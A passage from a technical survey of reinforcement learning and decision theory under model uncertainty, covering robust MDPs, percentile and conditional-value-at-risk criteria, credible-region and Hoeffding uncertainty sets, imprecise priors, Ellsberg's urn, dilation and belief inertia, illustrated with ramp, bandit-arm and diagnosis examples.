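Defenders of Bayesian methods can answer with Hüllermeier and Waegeman's point that learning always needs assumptions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* supports this answer, since the standard guarantees it surveys assume either that the chosen class of functions contains the true optimal values or that the class is closed under the Bellman update. A designer who uses a neural network does not know that either condition holds.

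The reply answers the objection that a Bayesian agent's model may exclude the true parameter value. After 50 successes in 100 attempts, a non-Bayesian learner that must choose between 0.3 and 0.6 by maximum likelihood also chooses 0.6. A wider model would help both learners. With a uniform prior over all values of θ, the same data give the Bayesian agent an estimate of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

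It is less convincing for the agent that never tries the better arm. A non-Bayesian agent with a bonus for unfamiliar actions needs no prior on θ and would soon try the arm. However, if Beta(1, 9) did describe the arms the agent meets, each first try would lose 0.45 on average, and only about one arm in 1,300 would be better than the sure payment. Whether the bonus helps overall therefore depends on how common good arms are, which is what the prior was supposed to describe.

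## Planning for the worst model in a set

An operator who has no defensible prior can still plan. A robust MDP keeps a set of possible models and gives none of them a probability. The usual objective is to find the policy whose expected return is highest under the worst model in the set:

max over π of [ min over *M* in 𝓜 of E(*G* | π, *M*) ]

Here π is a policy, 𝓜 is the set of models and *G* is the return.

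The max-min objective does not depend on which parameter describes the model. When the operator knew only that θ was between 0.2 and 0.6, the better action depended on whether the uniform distribution was over θ or over the average time. The longest average time is 5 minutes with either parameter, so a max-min robot takes the three-minute detour.

This treatment also works for the car of uncertain mass. Suppose the car must not be going faster than 10.2 metres per second after five seconds. The lightest car gains the most speed, so the engineers can limit the force to 1,938 newtons, and every car between 950 and 1,050 kg then meets the requirement. They can set this limit without assigning probabilities to the masses, but the heaviest car then reaches only 9.2 metres per second.

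### Finding the worst probabilities

In the most common robust MDPs, each transition probability has an interval. Badings and colleagues give an example in which an action leads to one state with a probability in [0.5, 0.8] and to another with a probability in [0.2, 0.4]. The two probabilities must sum to 1 and the second can be at most 0.4, so the first must be at least 0.6, even though its interval starts at 0.5. The first can be as high as 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for the second. If the first state is worth 10 and the second nothing, the action is worth 6 in the worst case and 8 in the best.

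A robust version of the Bellman equation repeats this calculation at every state:

V(*s*) = max over *a* of [ R(*s*, *a*) + γ min over *p* in 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of Σ *p*(*s′*) V(*s′*) ]

𝒫(*s*, *a*) is the set of transition probabilities that the operator considers possible for action *a* in state *s*. The agent picks the best action, and an imaginary adversary then picks the worst probabilities in that set for that action.

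### Why the sets must be independent

The equation lets the adversary choose separately for each state and action, which is correct only if a choice in one place never restricts a choice elsewhere. Researchers call a set of models with this property "rectangular". Many real uncertainties are not rectangular. Suppose a drone flies along a street and back, and the wind direction is unknown. The drone is on time with probability *p* on the way out and 1 − *p* on the way back, where *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8. Whatever *p* is, an average of one of the two flights is on time. A planner who chooses the worst *p* separately for each flight assumes the wind is against the drone both ways, and expects only 0.4 on-time flights.

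*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that an adversary who can choose independently at each state faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are sets of transition probabilities. Standard algorithms can solve this MDP. Without independence, even calculating the worst-case return of one given policy is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists.

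Grand-Clément's proof uses the classic hard problem of deciding whether a network of *N* points has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Each point becomes a state, and the agent has a single action and gets a reward of 1 whenever it is at the starting point. The set contains every transition matrix that uses only the network's links and in which the probabilities *into* each state also add up to one. This last condition couples the states and limits the average time between visits to the start to at most *N* steps. The adversary tries to keep the agent away from the start, but because of discounting, gaps between visits that vary around *N* steps give the agent a higher return than gaps of exactly *N*. The return therefore cannot fall below 1/(1 − γ^*N*), and it reaches that bound only if the adversary sends the agent on a round trip through all *N* points. A fast method for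 calculating the worst case would therefore also quickly determine whether such a trip exists.

Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, point out that model sets built from data often link the transition probabilities to one another. For example, a joint confidence region for all of them lets one be far from its estimate only if the others are close to theirs. In medicine, a patient's genetic background can also affect many transitions at once.

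### One unknown model, or a new choice at every step

A set of models can describe a system that is fixed but unknown, or one that an adversary may change at every step. Whether learning is useful depends on the interpretation. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with no reward, and the agent then returns to the start. The set contains two models, which differ in which action leads to the good state.

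An agent without memory does best by choosing at random, and with a discount factor of 0.9 its worst-case return is 2.37. If the model is fixed, an agent with memory can choose at random once, see where it ends up, and act correctly from then on, for a return of 4.29 under either model. If the adversary can switch models before each choice, the agent can't use the first result to predict the next, and 2.37 is again the best it can guarantee.

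Learning helps here because each model is bad for a different action. On the ramp, however, a low θ is bad for every attempt. When θ is either 0.2 or 0.6 and never changes, a robot that tries the ramp even once risks losing time if θ = 0.2, so the max-min policy takes the detour for every delivery. Similarly, in the choice between the arm with unknown θ and the sure payment of 0.55, the max-min agent never pulls the arm if the set includes θ = 0, no matter how many pulls remain. It makes the same mistake as the agent with the Beta(1, 9) prior, even though it never believed that the arm was probably bad.

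Wang and Si find a more favourable result for systems that run indefinitely and are judged by long-run average reward. They assume one fixed model, allow any coupling between states, and require roughly that no action can trap the agent for good. Any learning algorithm whose regret per step goes to zero across the whole set is then optimal in the max-min sense. On the ramp, a robot that always takes the detour and a robot that learns θ both guarantee a long-run average of at most three minutes per delivery, but the learning robot averages 1.67 minutes if θ is 0.6.

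A long-run average does not reflect early performance. For typical learning algorithms, the bound on the cumulative shortfall grows with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and Si therefore construct a policy that starts with the best plan for the worst model and keeps testing whether the data fit that model. If the data do not fit, the policy switches temporarily to a learning algorithm. The policy's worst-case shortfall stays below a constant that does not depend on the horizon.

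### Five values for the same data

Most operators have some data, which they can turn into a cautious estimate in several ways. Suppose ten pulls of an arm have produced eight payments of 1 and two of 0, and the alternative is a sure payment of 0.6. The table gives five values an agent might assign to the arm, calculated first from these ten pulls and then from 100 pulls with 80 successes. All but the fourth use a uniform prior.

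| Value of the arm | 8 in 10 | 80 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 5th percentile of the posterior | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Mean of the worst 5% of the posterior | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Hoeffding's 95% lower bound | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Lowest value the posterior allows | 0 | 0 |

After ten pulls, only the posterior mean favours the arm. After 100, every value except the last favours it. The last value never changes, because a Beta posterior gives some density to every θ above 0, even after a million successes. An agent that plans for the worst model with any posterior density therefore learns nothing from its data. Ni and colleagues note that a policy's average return over a posterior is never lower than its return under the worst model the posterior allows, and here the difference between the two is as large as it could be.

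Hoeffding's inequality needs no prior. For *n* independent outcomes between 0 and 1, the observed frequency exceeds the true mean by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)) with probability at most δ. For ten pulls and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.39, so the lower bound is 0.8 − 0.39 = 0.41. Badings and colleagues call the inequality very conservative in practice. An exact binomial calculation, which also uses no prior, gives a lower bound of 0.49. About two thirds of the gap between 0.41 and 0.53 therefore comes from the looseness of the inequality, and the rest comes from the prior.

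The two 95 percent guarantees also differ in meaning. Hoeffding's bound is correct for at least 95 percent of possible datasets, whatever θ is, while the posterior percentile has a 95 percent probability of being correct given this dataset, if the prior is right. For an arm with θ = 0.52, ten pulls give eight or more successes 7 percent of the time, which puts the percentile above θ. The percentile's failure rate is exactly 5 percent only when averaged over the prior.

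### The percentile criterion and the tail

The second row of the table is a simple case of the percentile criterion, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues attribute to a 2010 paper by Delage and Mannor. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest guaranteed value *y*:

max *y* such that P( E[*G* | π, *M*] ≥ *y* ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability in the percentile criterion is over models *M* drawn from the posterior. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, point out that δ = 0 gives the worst-case return and δ = 0.5 gives the median return. A designer can therefore set the degree of caution by choosing δ.

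For a single arm, the criterion is easy to calculate because a higher θ is always better. In an MDP, a model that is bad for one policy may be good for another, so the agent cannot rank the models before choosing a policy. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general. Delage and Mannor therefore proposed an approximation whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of observations of the least-tried state-action pair.

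A percentile does not reflect how bad the cases beyond it are. Suppose an action has an expected return of 0.9 under models with 96 percent of the posterior probability, and of −100 under the rest. Its 5th percentile is 0.9. Conditional value at risk, the third row of the table, is the average over the worst 5 percent of cases, which here is about −80. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, prefers it for this reason and because the conditional value at risk of two strategies combined, computed on losses, is never higher than the sum of their separate values, which is not always true of percentiles.

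Rigter applies the measure to the total return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, so that the agent guards against bad luck as well as bad models. The percentile criterion guards only against bad models, because it averages over luck within each one. For example, a single pull of an arm known to pay 1 with probability 0.75 is worth 0.75 under the percentile criterion, even though the worst 5 percent of its outcomes are 0. The percentile criterion is more suitable if the agent will use the policy many times, since good and bad luck then average out.

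In problems with several steps, it also matters when the agent applies the measure. In Rigter's example, a system makes two random moves, which gives four equally likely runs. The two worst runs cost 4 and 2, so the average over the worst half of complete runs is 3. If the agent instead considers only the worse half of the possibilities at each move, it gets 4, because it assumes the worse outcome both times. This second method allows ordinary dynamic programming but can be much more cautious.

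### Sets built from credible regions

Another way to approximate the percentile criterion is to build a set that contains the true model with 95 percent posterior probability and solve the robust MDP for that set. If the true model is in the set, the resulting policy's return is at least the worst-case value over the set, so that value is a lower bound on the return with 95 percent probability.

The guarantee from planning for the worst model in a set can be correct even if the true model is outside the set. For an arm with 8 successes in 10 pulls, the central 95 percent credible interval for the success rate runs from 0.48 to 0.94, so the worst value is 0.48. This interval leaves out 2.5 percent of the probability at each end, but the guarantee also holds for rates above 0.94. Leaving out only the lowest 5 percent would raise the worst value to 0.53.

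This waste increases with the number of possible next states. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three next states whose probabilities have a Dirichlet posterior with counts 10, 10 and 1. The first two states each give a reward of 0.25 and the third gives −1, so the average return is 0.19. With 80 percent confidence, a credible region guarantees only 0.025, while the percentile is 0.17 by their estimate and 0.15 by an exact calculation. The region has to allow for errors in how probability is split between the first two states, even though that split does not affect the return. Their algorithm avoids sets and takes a percentile of the posterior at each step of the Bellman equation. Its guarantee is a lower bound on the best possible one, but a tighter bound than credible regions give.

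Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, compared credible regions with sets based on Hoeffding's inequality. For *S* states, *A* actions and *n* observations of a state-action pair, the Hoeffding set contains all distributions *p* whose total difference from the observed frequencies *p̄* satisfies

Σ |*p*(*s′*) − *p̄*(*s′*)| ≤ √( (2/*n*) ln(*SA* 2^*S* / δ) )

For the Chain with δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.32 after ten observations and 0.42 after 100. Two distributions can differ by at most 2, so the set excludes nothing while the bound is above 2. With 1,000 states and two actions, this lasts until the agent has seen more than 350 transitions from the same state-action pair.

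To construct a credible region, Petrik and Russel draw many distributions from the posterior, sort them by distance from the mean, and choose the smallest radius that covers the required share. They also propose a method that makes the set only as large as needed for the guarantee to hold for the policy it finally recommends. A 95 percent guarantee is allowed to be too high in 5 percent of datasets. In a test with one action and five next states, the rate was 0 percent for Hoeffding sets and credible regions, which were therefore more cautious than necessary, and about 5 percent for the new method. In full MDPs, it was 0 percent for all three. In *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel and Petrik (2018) had found that the method's bounds were almost twice as tight as those from credible regions in a problem about controlling an invasive species, and that the guarantee was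 never too high.

The shape of the set can matter even more than its size. In *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019) gave more weight to errors in the probabilities of next states with unusually high or low values. The table shows the returns they could guarantee with 95 percent confidence.

| Problem | Hoeffding set | Credible region | Hoeffding set, weighted | Credible region, weighted |
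|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim (a standard test) | 490 | 2,278 | 655 | 21,591 |
| Ordering stock | 184 | 295 | 233 | 419 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3.5 | 23.9 | 24.7 | 26.4 |
| Controlling a pest population | −110,656 | −107,348 | −89,607 | −7,552 |

Credible regions gave the higher guarantee in every row, but in the pole problem a weighted Hoeffding set did slightly better than an unweighted credible region. The comparison also favours the Bayesian method, since its prior allowed only next states that had occurred in the data. In Petrik and Russell's RiverSwim tests, where the prior was uniform over all states, credible regions improved only slightly on Hoeffding sets. They improved more where the prior contained real knowledge, such as a model of population growth.

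Researchers are also extending these methods to other settings. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* applies percentiles of a posterior to agents that are still collecting data, and *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses robustness to epistemic uncertainty when learning from fixed datasets.

### When the worst case is too cautious

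A max-min policy may do worse in nearly all cases to do better in one that is very unlikely. Rigter calls this a shortcoming of the robust approach and adds that independent sets make it worse, because every state and action can then take its worst value at the same time.

One remedy is to limit how often the adversary may depart from the estimated probabilities. The model called "lightning does not strike twice" allows at most *k* departures in a run. Suppose a robot passes ten doors, each of which opens at once with an estimated probability of 0.8 and a worst-case probability of 0.5. A planner who assumes the worst case at every door expects five to open at once, while one who assumes it at only two doors expects 7.4. Grand-Clément warns that the standard version of this model assumes the agent can see how many departures have occurred. In practice, a robot sees only whether a door opened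 at once, and either result is possible under both probabilities.

Another remedy is to change the objective to minimax regret, which compares a policy with the best policy for each model and minimises the largest difference. Suppose θ is between 0.25 and 0.8. The ramp takes up to four minutes on average, so a max-min robot takes the three-minute detour. Always trying the ramp takes at most one minute longer on average than the best policy (at θ = 0.25), while always taking the detour can take 1.75 minutes longer (at θ = 0.8). If the robot must commit to one of the two, minimax regret favours the ramp. Like the max-min objective, minimax regret needs no probabilities over models, but it also counts missed opportunities as losses.

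### Where the bounds come from

A set of models built from a posterior depends on the prior. After 8 successes in 10 pulls, the 5th percentile of the arm's success probability is 0.53 under a uniform prior, 0.27 under the pessimistic Beta(1, 9) and 0.70 under the equally strong but optimistic Beta(9, 1). A planner using that percentile would take the sure payment of 0.6 under the first two priors and pull the arm under the third. Calling the result "robust" does not settle which prior is right, and someone who finds all three acceptable would have to plan with a set of priors.

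Hoeffding's bound avoids this problem, but Badings and colleagues note that it requires independent samples from a fixed distribution, so it does not apply to a ramp that wears smooth or one that stays wet or dry all day. Most robust methods also require the designer to know which transitions are possible.

When the set comes from someone's judgement, the max-min choice can depend entirely on where the set ends. If an operator believes that θ is between 0.35 and 0.9, the ramp's worst average time is 2.9 minutes, and the max-min choice is the ramp. With a lower limit of 0.3, the worst average time is 3.3 minutes, and the max-min choice is the detour. Under a uniform distribution over either range, the ramp's average time is between 1.7 and 1.9 minutes, which is clearly better than the detour, so the Bayesian choice is the ramp in both cases.

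The range for the car's mass also needs evidence, because the guarantee covers only masses within that range. A car that weighs 930 kg would reach 10.4 metres per second under the force chosen to keep every car in the range below 10.2.

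## Sets of priors in place of a single prior

Someone who finds several priors acceptable can keep them all, apply Bayes' rule to each, and look for conclusions that hold under every one. Orthodox Bayesians reply that a rational agent has exactly one prior, and they give two classic arguments, one about betting prices and the other about preferences between actions.

### One price for buying and selling

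The statistician Bruno de Finetti measured degrees of belief by betting prices. Take a ticket that pays 1 if the robot's next attempt at the ramp succeeds. An agent's degree of belief in success is the price at which it is equally willing to buy the ticket and to sell it. The argument that such prices must be probabilities has three premises:

1. The agent has one such price for every event.
2. It will trade any combination of tickets at its prices.
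3. Prices that expose the agent to a certain loss are irrational.

Suppose the agent's price is 0.6 for the success ticket and 0.5 for a ticket on failure. A trader can sell the agent both for 1.10. Exactly one of them pays 1, so the agent loses 0.10 whatever happens. If the prices were 0.4 and 0.5, the trader would buy both from the agent for 0.90 and collect 1. The agent avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to 1. Similar combinations of tickets guarantee a loss if the agent's prices break the other rules of probability.

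Critics dispute the premise that an agent must buy and sell a ticket at the same price. An agent might buy the success ticket for up to 0.67, sell it for 0.83 or more, and do neither in between. It would then buy the failure ticket for up to 0.17 and sell it for 0.33 or more. Buying both tickets costs at most 0.84 and selling both brings in at least 1.16, so the agent avoids a certain loss without having a single price for each ticket.

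The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) adds that an agent with a single price for a bet must always find at least one side acceptable, because the two sides have opposite expected values. An agent with separate buying and selling prices can decline both. The philosopher Jon Williamson defends the single price as the better standard for what a degree of belief is. But a clear standard does not guarantee that there is a single price to measure, and engineers who know only a wide range for the car's mass may not have one.

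### Ellsberg's urn

Leonard Savage derives probabilities and utilities together from preferences between actions. One of his axioms, completeness, requires the agent to rank any two actions. Another, the sure-thing principle, applies when two actions have the same outcome if some event occurs, and requires that the choice between them not depend on what that shared outcome is.

Daniel Ellsberg proposed a test of these axioms in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single prior fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than black and the second implies the reverse. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in what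 a yellow ball pays, and within each pair it pays the same for both bets.

Ellsberg's choices do fit a set of priors in which the probability of red is always 1/3 and the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The guaranteed chance of winning, which is the lowest chance under any prior in the set, is 1/3 for red and 0 for black. It is 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". An agent that picks the bet with the higher guaranteed chance makes both of Ellsberg's choices.

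Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) consider this aversion to unknown probabilities ubiquitous in the real world. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some experiments in which Ellsberg's pattern is rarer than people usually suppose. How common these choices are does not settle whether they are rational.

### Are the choices mistakes?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that avoiding bets on an urn with unknown odds is a mistake. In everyday life, someone who offers a bet may have influenced the odds, so it is sensible to avoid bets with unknown odds. People then apply this habit to an urn that nobody is manipulating. Their test of rationality is whether people would stand by their choices after seeing an analysis of them. They also show what happens when the choices extend over time.

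Suppose each winning bet pays 10. An agent can bet on "red or yellow" for free, or pay a fee of 1 for a different bet. The second bet also pays 10 if the ball is yellow. If the ball is not yellow, the agent learns this and then bets on red or black. It plans to choose black, which would make the second bet equivalent to a bet on "black or yellow". The agent pays the fee because this plan guarantees an expected payment of 5.67 after the fee, compared with 3.33 for the free bet.

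The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow and updates every prior in the set. The probability of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1, and that of black from 0 to 2/3. Red has the higher minimum probability, so the agent abandons its plan and bets on red. It has paid 1 and ended up with the bet on "red or yellow", which it could have had for free.

An agent that foresees this can avoid the loss, but it would then pay up to 3.33 not to learn whether the ball is yellow, because without that information it can keep its bet on black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially odd, since the usual reason for using a set of priors is a lack of information.

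An agent that can commit to its plans has a different problem, because a cost that should no longer matter can affect its later choices. Suppose it can pay a fee to add the prize for yellow, and then bets on red or black if it learns that the ball is not yellow. If the fee is 3, it pays and later bets on black, but if the fee is 4, it declines and later bets on red. Its knowledge and the remaining bets are the same in both cases when it makes that later bet.

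In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi answers that these consequences are trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown. An agent may refuse free information that it considers useful in order to keep a plan that it values more.

This answer explains the behaviour but does not make the paid-for free bet any less embarrassing. However, the criticism applies to agents that rank all actions and dislike unknown odds, as the worst-case rule requires. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly set aside minimax regret and theories with incomplete preferences. A set of priors can therefore describe someone's beliefs reasonably even if the worst-case rule is a poor way to act on them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's point about manipulation also matters for engineering, because planning for the worst makes most sense against an opponent, and no opponent chooses the car's mass.

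### Credal sets and lower expectations

*Imprecise Markov Chains and Their Limit Behaviour* (De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur, 2008) defines a credal set as a closed, convex set of probability distributions. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. With three possible outcomes, the distributions that give no outcome a probability above 1/2 form a credal set. Those that give at least one outcome a probability of 1/2 or more do not, because three of them each assign probability 1 to a different outcome, and the average of those three gives every outcome 1/3.

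For a credal set 𝒫 and a payment *g* that depends on the outcome, the lower and upper expectations are

E̲(*g*) = min over *p* in 𝒫 of E_p(*g*), and Ē(*g*) = max over *p* in 𝒫 of E_p(*g*)

The lower and upper expectations of *g* correspond to the highest price at which the agent would buy *g* and the lowest at which it would sell. Intervals for single outcomes do not contain all the information in the set of priors. In Ellsberg's urn, a ticket on black and a ticket on yellow each have a lower expectation of 0, but the two together have a lower expectation of 2/3.

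Credal sets can arise even when every available probability is exact. If each of two ramps works with probability 0.8 and the operator does not know how their failures are related, the probability that both work lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Choosing 0.64 would require assuming that the failures are independent.

A convex credal set can include distributions that every expert rules out. Suppose one expert thinks two ramps are independent and each works with probability 1/3, and another thinks they are independent and each works with probability 2/3. A convex set that contains both experts' distributions also contains their average. Under the average, each ramp works with probability 1/2 and both work with probability 5/18. If the ramps were independent, both would work with probability 1/4, so they are dependent under the average.

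De Cooman and colleagues apply the definitions to systems whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in credal sets. Suppose a dry floor becomes wet within the hour with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and a wet floor dries with a probability between 0.3 and 0.4. In the long run, the probability that the floor is wet lies between 0.2 and 0.4, whatever anyone believes about the floor today. A range remains because the transition probabilities are still uncertain. De Cooman and colleagues prove that, under quite weak conditions, such bounds converge to values that do not depend on beliefs about the starting state.

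The worst-case step in a robust MDP is a lower expectation of the same kind. Unlike a robust MDP's uncertainty set, a set of priors contains distributions over the unknown parameter, so the agent can learn by applying Bayes' rule to each prior. The agent drops any prior under which the observed data were impossible.

### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Peter Walley introduced the best-known set of priors for counts in 1996. In the imprecise Dirichlet model, the starting counts must add up to a fixed number *s*, but the agent allows every way of dividing them among the outcomes. For the ramp with *s* = 2, the set contains Beta(2*t*, 2 − 2*t*) for every *t* between 0 and 1. The uniform prior is the case *t* = 1/2. After *k* successes in *n* attempts, the predictive probability of success ranges

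from *k*/(*n* + 2) to (*k* + 2)/(*n* + 2)

| Data | Lowest | Uniform prior | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 8 successes in 10 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 80 successes in 100 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) explains the appeal of the imprecise Dirichlet model by two principles. Ignorance should favour no outcome over another, and the probability of an event should not depend on how many other outcomes the modeller lists. A uniform distribution violates the second principle, and so do starting counts of 1/2. With those counts, after 100 identical transitions, the predictive probability of the same transition falls from 96 to 17 percent if the modeller lists 1,000 next states instead of ten. The imprecise Dirichlet model gives a range of 98 to 100 percent in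 both cases.

The designer still has to choose *s*, which determines how quickly the bounds converge, as *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021) notes. If the robot has never fallen off the ramp in 100 attempts, *s* = 2 gives an upper probability of 2 percent for a fall on the next attempt, while *s* = 10 gives 9 percent. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which studies failures that disable several components at once, concludes that with *s* = 2 the model learns too fast from the fact that an outcome has never occurred.

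The same study recommends a range for *s* when the set reflects real prior knowledge. Suppose the operator expects a success rate between 0.2 and 0.4 and allows *s* to be anything from 2 to 10. Three successes in ten attempts agree with this expectation and give an interval of [0.25, 0.35]. Eight successes in ten contradict it and give [0.50, 0.73], more than twice as wide. With *s* fixed at 10, both intervals would be 0.10 wide, so their widths would not show the conflict between the prior and the data.

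### Dependence on the prior and sampling error

The interval from the imprecise Dirichlet model measures only how much the prediction depends on the choice of prior. Its width is 2/(*n* + 2), so ten times as much data makes it almost ten times narrower, while sampling error falls only by a factor of about three. After 80 successes in 100 attempts, the interval is 0.02 wide, while the posterior standard deviation of θ under the uniform prior is 0.04.

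The difference can change a decision. After 8 successes in 10 pulls, an agent can pull the arm again or take a sure payment of 0.6. An agent with a set of priors is cautious about its prior but otherwise risk-neutral. The arm's lowest predictive probability is 0.67, so this agent pulls the arm. An agent that uses a percentile rule accepts a single prior and is cautious about θ. Under the uniform prior, the 5th percentile of the posterior is 0.53, so this agent takes the payment.

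An agent can be cautious about both the unknown parameter and the choice of prior by calculating the 5th percentile under every prior in the set and using the lowest value. After 8 successes in 10 trials, the percentile ranges from 0.44 to 0.64, so the agent takes the sure payment. After 80 successes in 100, the lowest value is about 0.71, so the agent chooses the arm.

### Acting on a set of priors

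A sure payment of 0.6 is below the whole interval [0.67, 0.83], so the arm is better under every prior. If the sure payment is 0.7, which action is better depends on the prior. The worst-case rule selects the sure payment. A more permissive rule ranks one action above another only if the first has the higher expected value under every prior, so it permits both actions here.

This lack of a ranking differs from indifference. An indifferent agent would take the sure payment if it rose slightly, but this agent still has no ranking when the payment rises from 0.70 to 0.71. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argues that such indecision can be a duty, because a complete ranking would go beyond what the evidence supports.

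The philosopher Adam Elga devised a problem for agents of this kind. Someone offers two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a profit of 5. But each bet alone has an expected value anywhere between −10 and 15, so the permissive rule allows the agent to refuse both, and the worst-case rule, applied to one bet at a time, requires it to.

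Elga concluded that rational agents need a single probability, but later acknowledged that some decision rules for sets of probabilities forbid refusing both bets. The worst-case rule does so if the agent applies it to its total winnings, because taking both bets guarantees 5 and no other plan guarantees more than 0. After taking the first bet, the agent still has a reason to take the second, because stopping would risk losing 10.

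Exploration is harder to restore. The imprecise Dirichlet model includes priors that put almost all their probability on values of θ near 0, so a worst-case agent offered a sure payment of 0.55 never tries an unknown arm, just like the max-min agent whose set of models includes θ = 0. The permissive rule allows exploration but never requires it.

A narrower set of priors can require exploration. If *t* must be between 0.25 and 0.75, a first pull lowers expected reward by 0.30 under the most pessimistic prior, and knowing θ exactly would raise it by about 0.026 on every later pull. Over a long enough horizon, exploring is better under every prior in the set. The operator then has to justify the limits on *t*.

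### Evidence that widens the interval

With a set of priors, an observation can make an agent less certain whatever the observation turns out to be, which statisticians call dilation. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2004) describes a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but the doctor has no idea which.

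Suppose a third of such patients have tuberculosis and the city has two districts, north and south. Let *a* be the share of tuberculosis patients who live in the north, and *b* the share of flu patients who do. For a patient from the north,

P(tuberculosis | north) = *a* / (*a* + 2*b*)

The doctor knows nothing about *a* and *b*, so this probability can be anything from 0 (if *a* = 0) to 1 (if *b* = 0). The same is true for a patient from the south. The doctor starts with a probability of exactly 1/3 and knows that learning either address will widen it to the interval [0, 1].

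Using the address also makes the doctor's decisions worse. A doctor who ignores it diagnoses flu and is wrong a third of the time. If the doctor uses it, the worst-case rule recommends tossing a coin to choose between the diagnoses, which is wrong half the time. Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the address gives the best worst-case result of any rule, provided the doctor knows nothing about the correlation and the loss from an error does not depend on the address.

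The philosopher Roger White objects that someone who knows their probability will be [0, 1] tomorrow should adopt it today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two possible results give the same interval, but individual priors can give different probabilities after each result. A prior under which northern patients almost certainly have tuberculosis may also imply that southern patients almost certainly do not. Under each prior, the average of the two later probabilities is still 1/3.

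This makes dilation coherent as a description of belief, but the doctor still has to choose a diagnosis. A Bayesian with a single prior never expects to lose by using free information. With independent uniform priors on *a* and *b*, the probability of tuberculosis for the first patient stays at 1/3 whatever the address. If that patient comes from the north and has tuberculosis, the probability for the next northern patient rises to 0.4. Grünwald and Halpern show that when there are few earlier patients, default priors of this kind can also lead to worse decisions than ignoring the address, because the resulting probabilities change too much in response to small samples.

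Complete ignorance of the correlation causes the extreme result. If the doctor knows that *a* and *b* differ by a factor of at most 1.5, the probability for a northern patient lies between 0.25 and 0.43, and flu remains the best diagnosis.

### Sets too wide to learn from

An agent that admits every possible prior never learns. Suppose θ is either 0.5 or 0.2, and the prior probability that θ is 0.5 can be anything from 0 to 1. Whatever the data, a prior probability of 0 stays at 0, a prior probability of 1 stays at 1, and the values in between still fill the whole interval after updating. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

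Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem is quite general for sets that include every prior compatible with the evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that it does not arise for a large class of sets. In the ramp example, excluding the extreme priors is enough to avoid it. If the prior probability that the success rate is 0.5 lies between 10 and 90 percent, 8 successes in 10 attempts raise it to between 98.5 and 99.98 percent.

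The imprecise Dirichlet model starts with an interval of [0, 1], which still narrows with data because one success proves that θ is not 0 and one failure proves that it is not 1. Piatti and colleagues prove that this can fail when observations are unreliable. If a medical test is sometimes wrong and the model includes its error rates, the interval for the next patient's true condition remains [0, 1] after any number of results. This holds however small the error rates are, as long as they are not zero.

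The same thing happens if the robot's sensor has a one-in-a-million chance of reporting each outcome wrongly. Some priors in the set put so much probability near θ = 0 that, under them, eight reported successes are more likely to be eight sensor errors. Including the error rate therefore prevents all learning with this set of priors, whereas with a single uniform prior it would hardly change the prediction, and most modellers would leave it out.

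Limiting *t* to values between 0.01 and 0.99 restores an interval of about [0.67, 0.83] after 8 reported successes in 10. But the operator then claims to know, before seeing any data, that the probability of success is at least 1 percent. Piatti and colleagues accept this kind of assumption. They suggest using beliefs that are weak but stronger than near-ignorance, even if this means giving up one of the two principles that motivated the model.

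### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and others began to develop in 2020, keeps the worst-case rule but changes the updating so that agents do not abandon their plans. Its main motivation is misspecification, since no agent can have a complete model of a world that contains itself and other agents. Infra-Bayesianism therefore allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world, and the agent assumes the worst case for the rest. For example, a hypothesis may specify only that an arm pays with a probability of at least 0.4.

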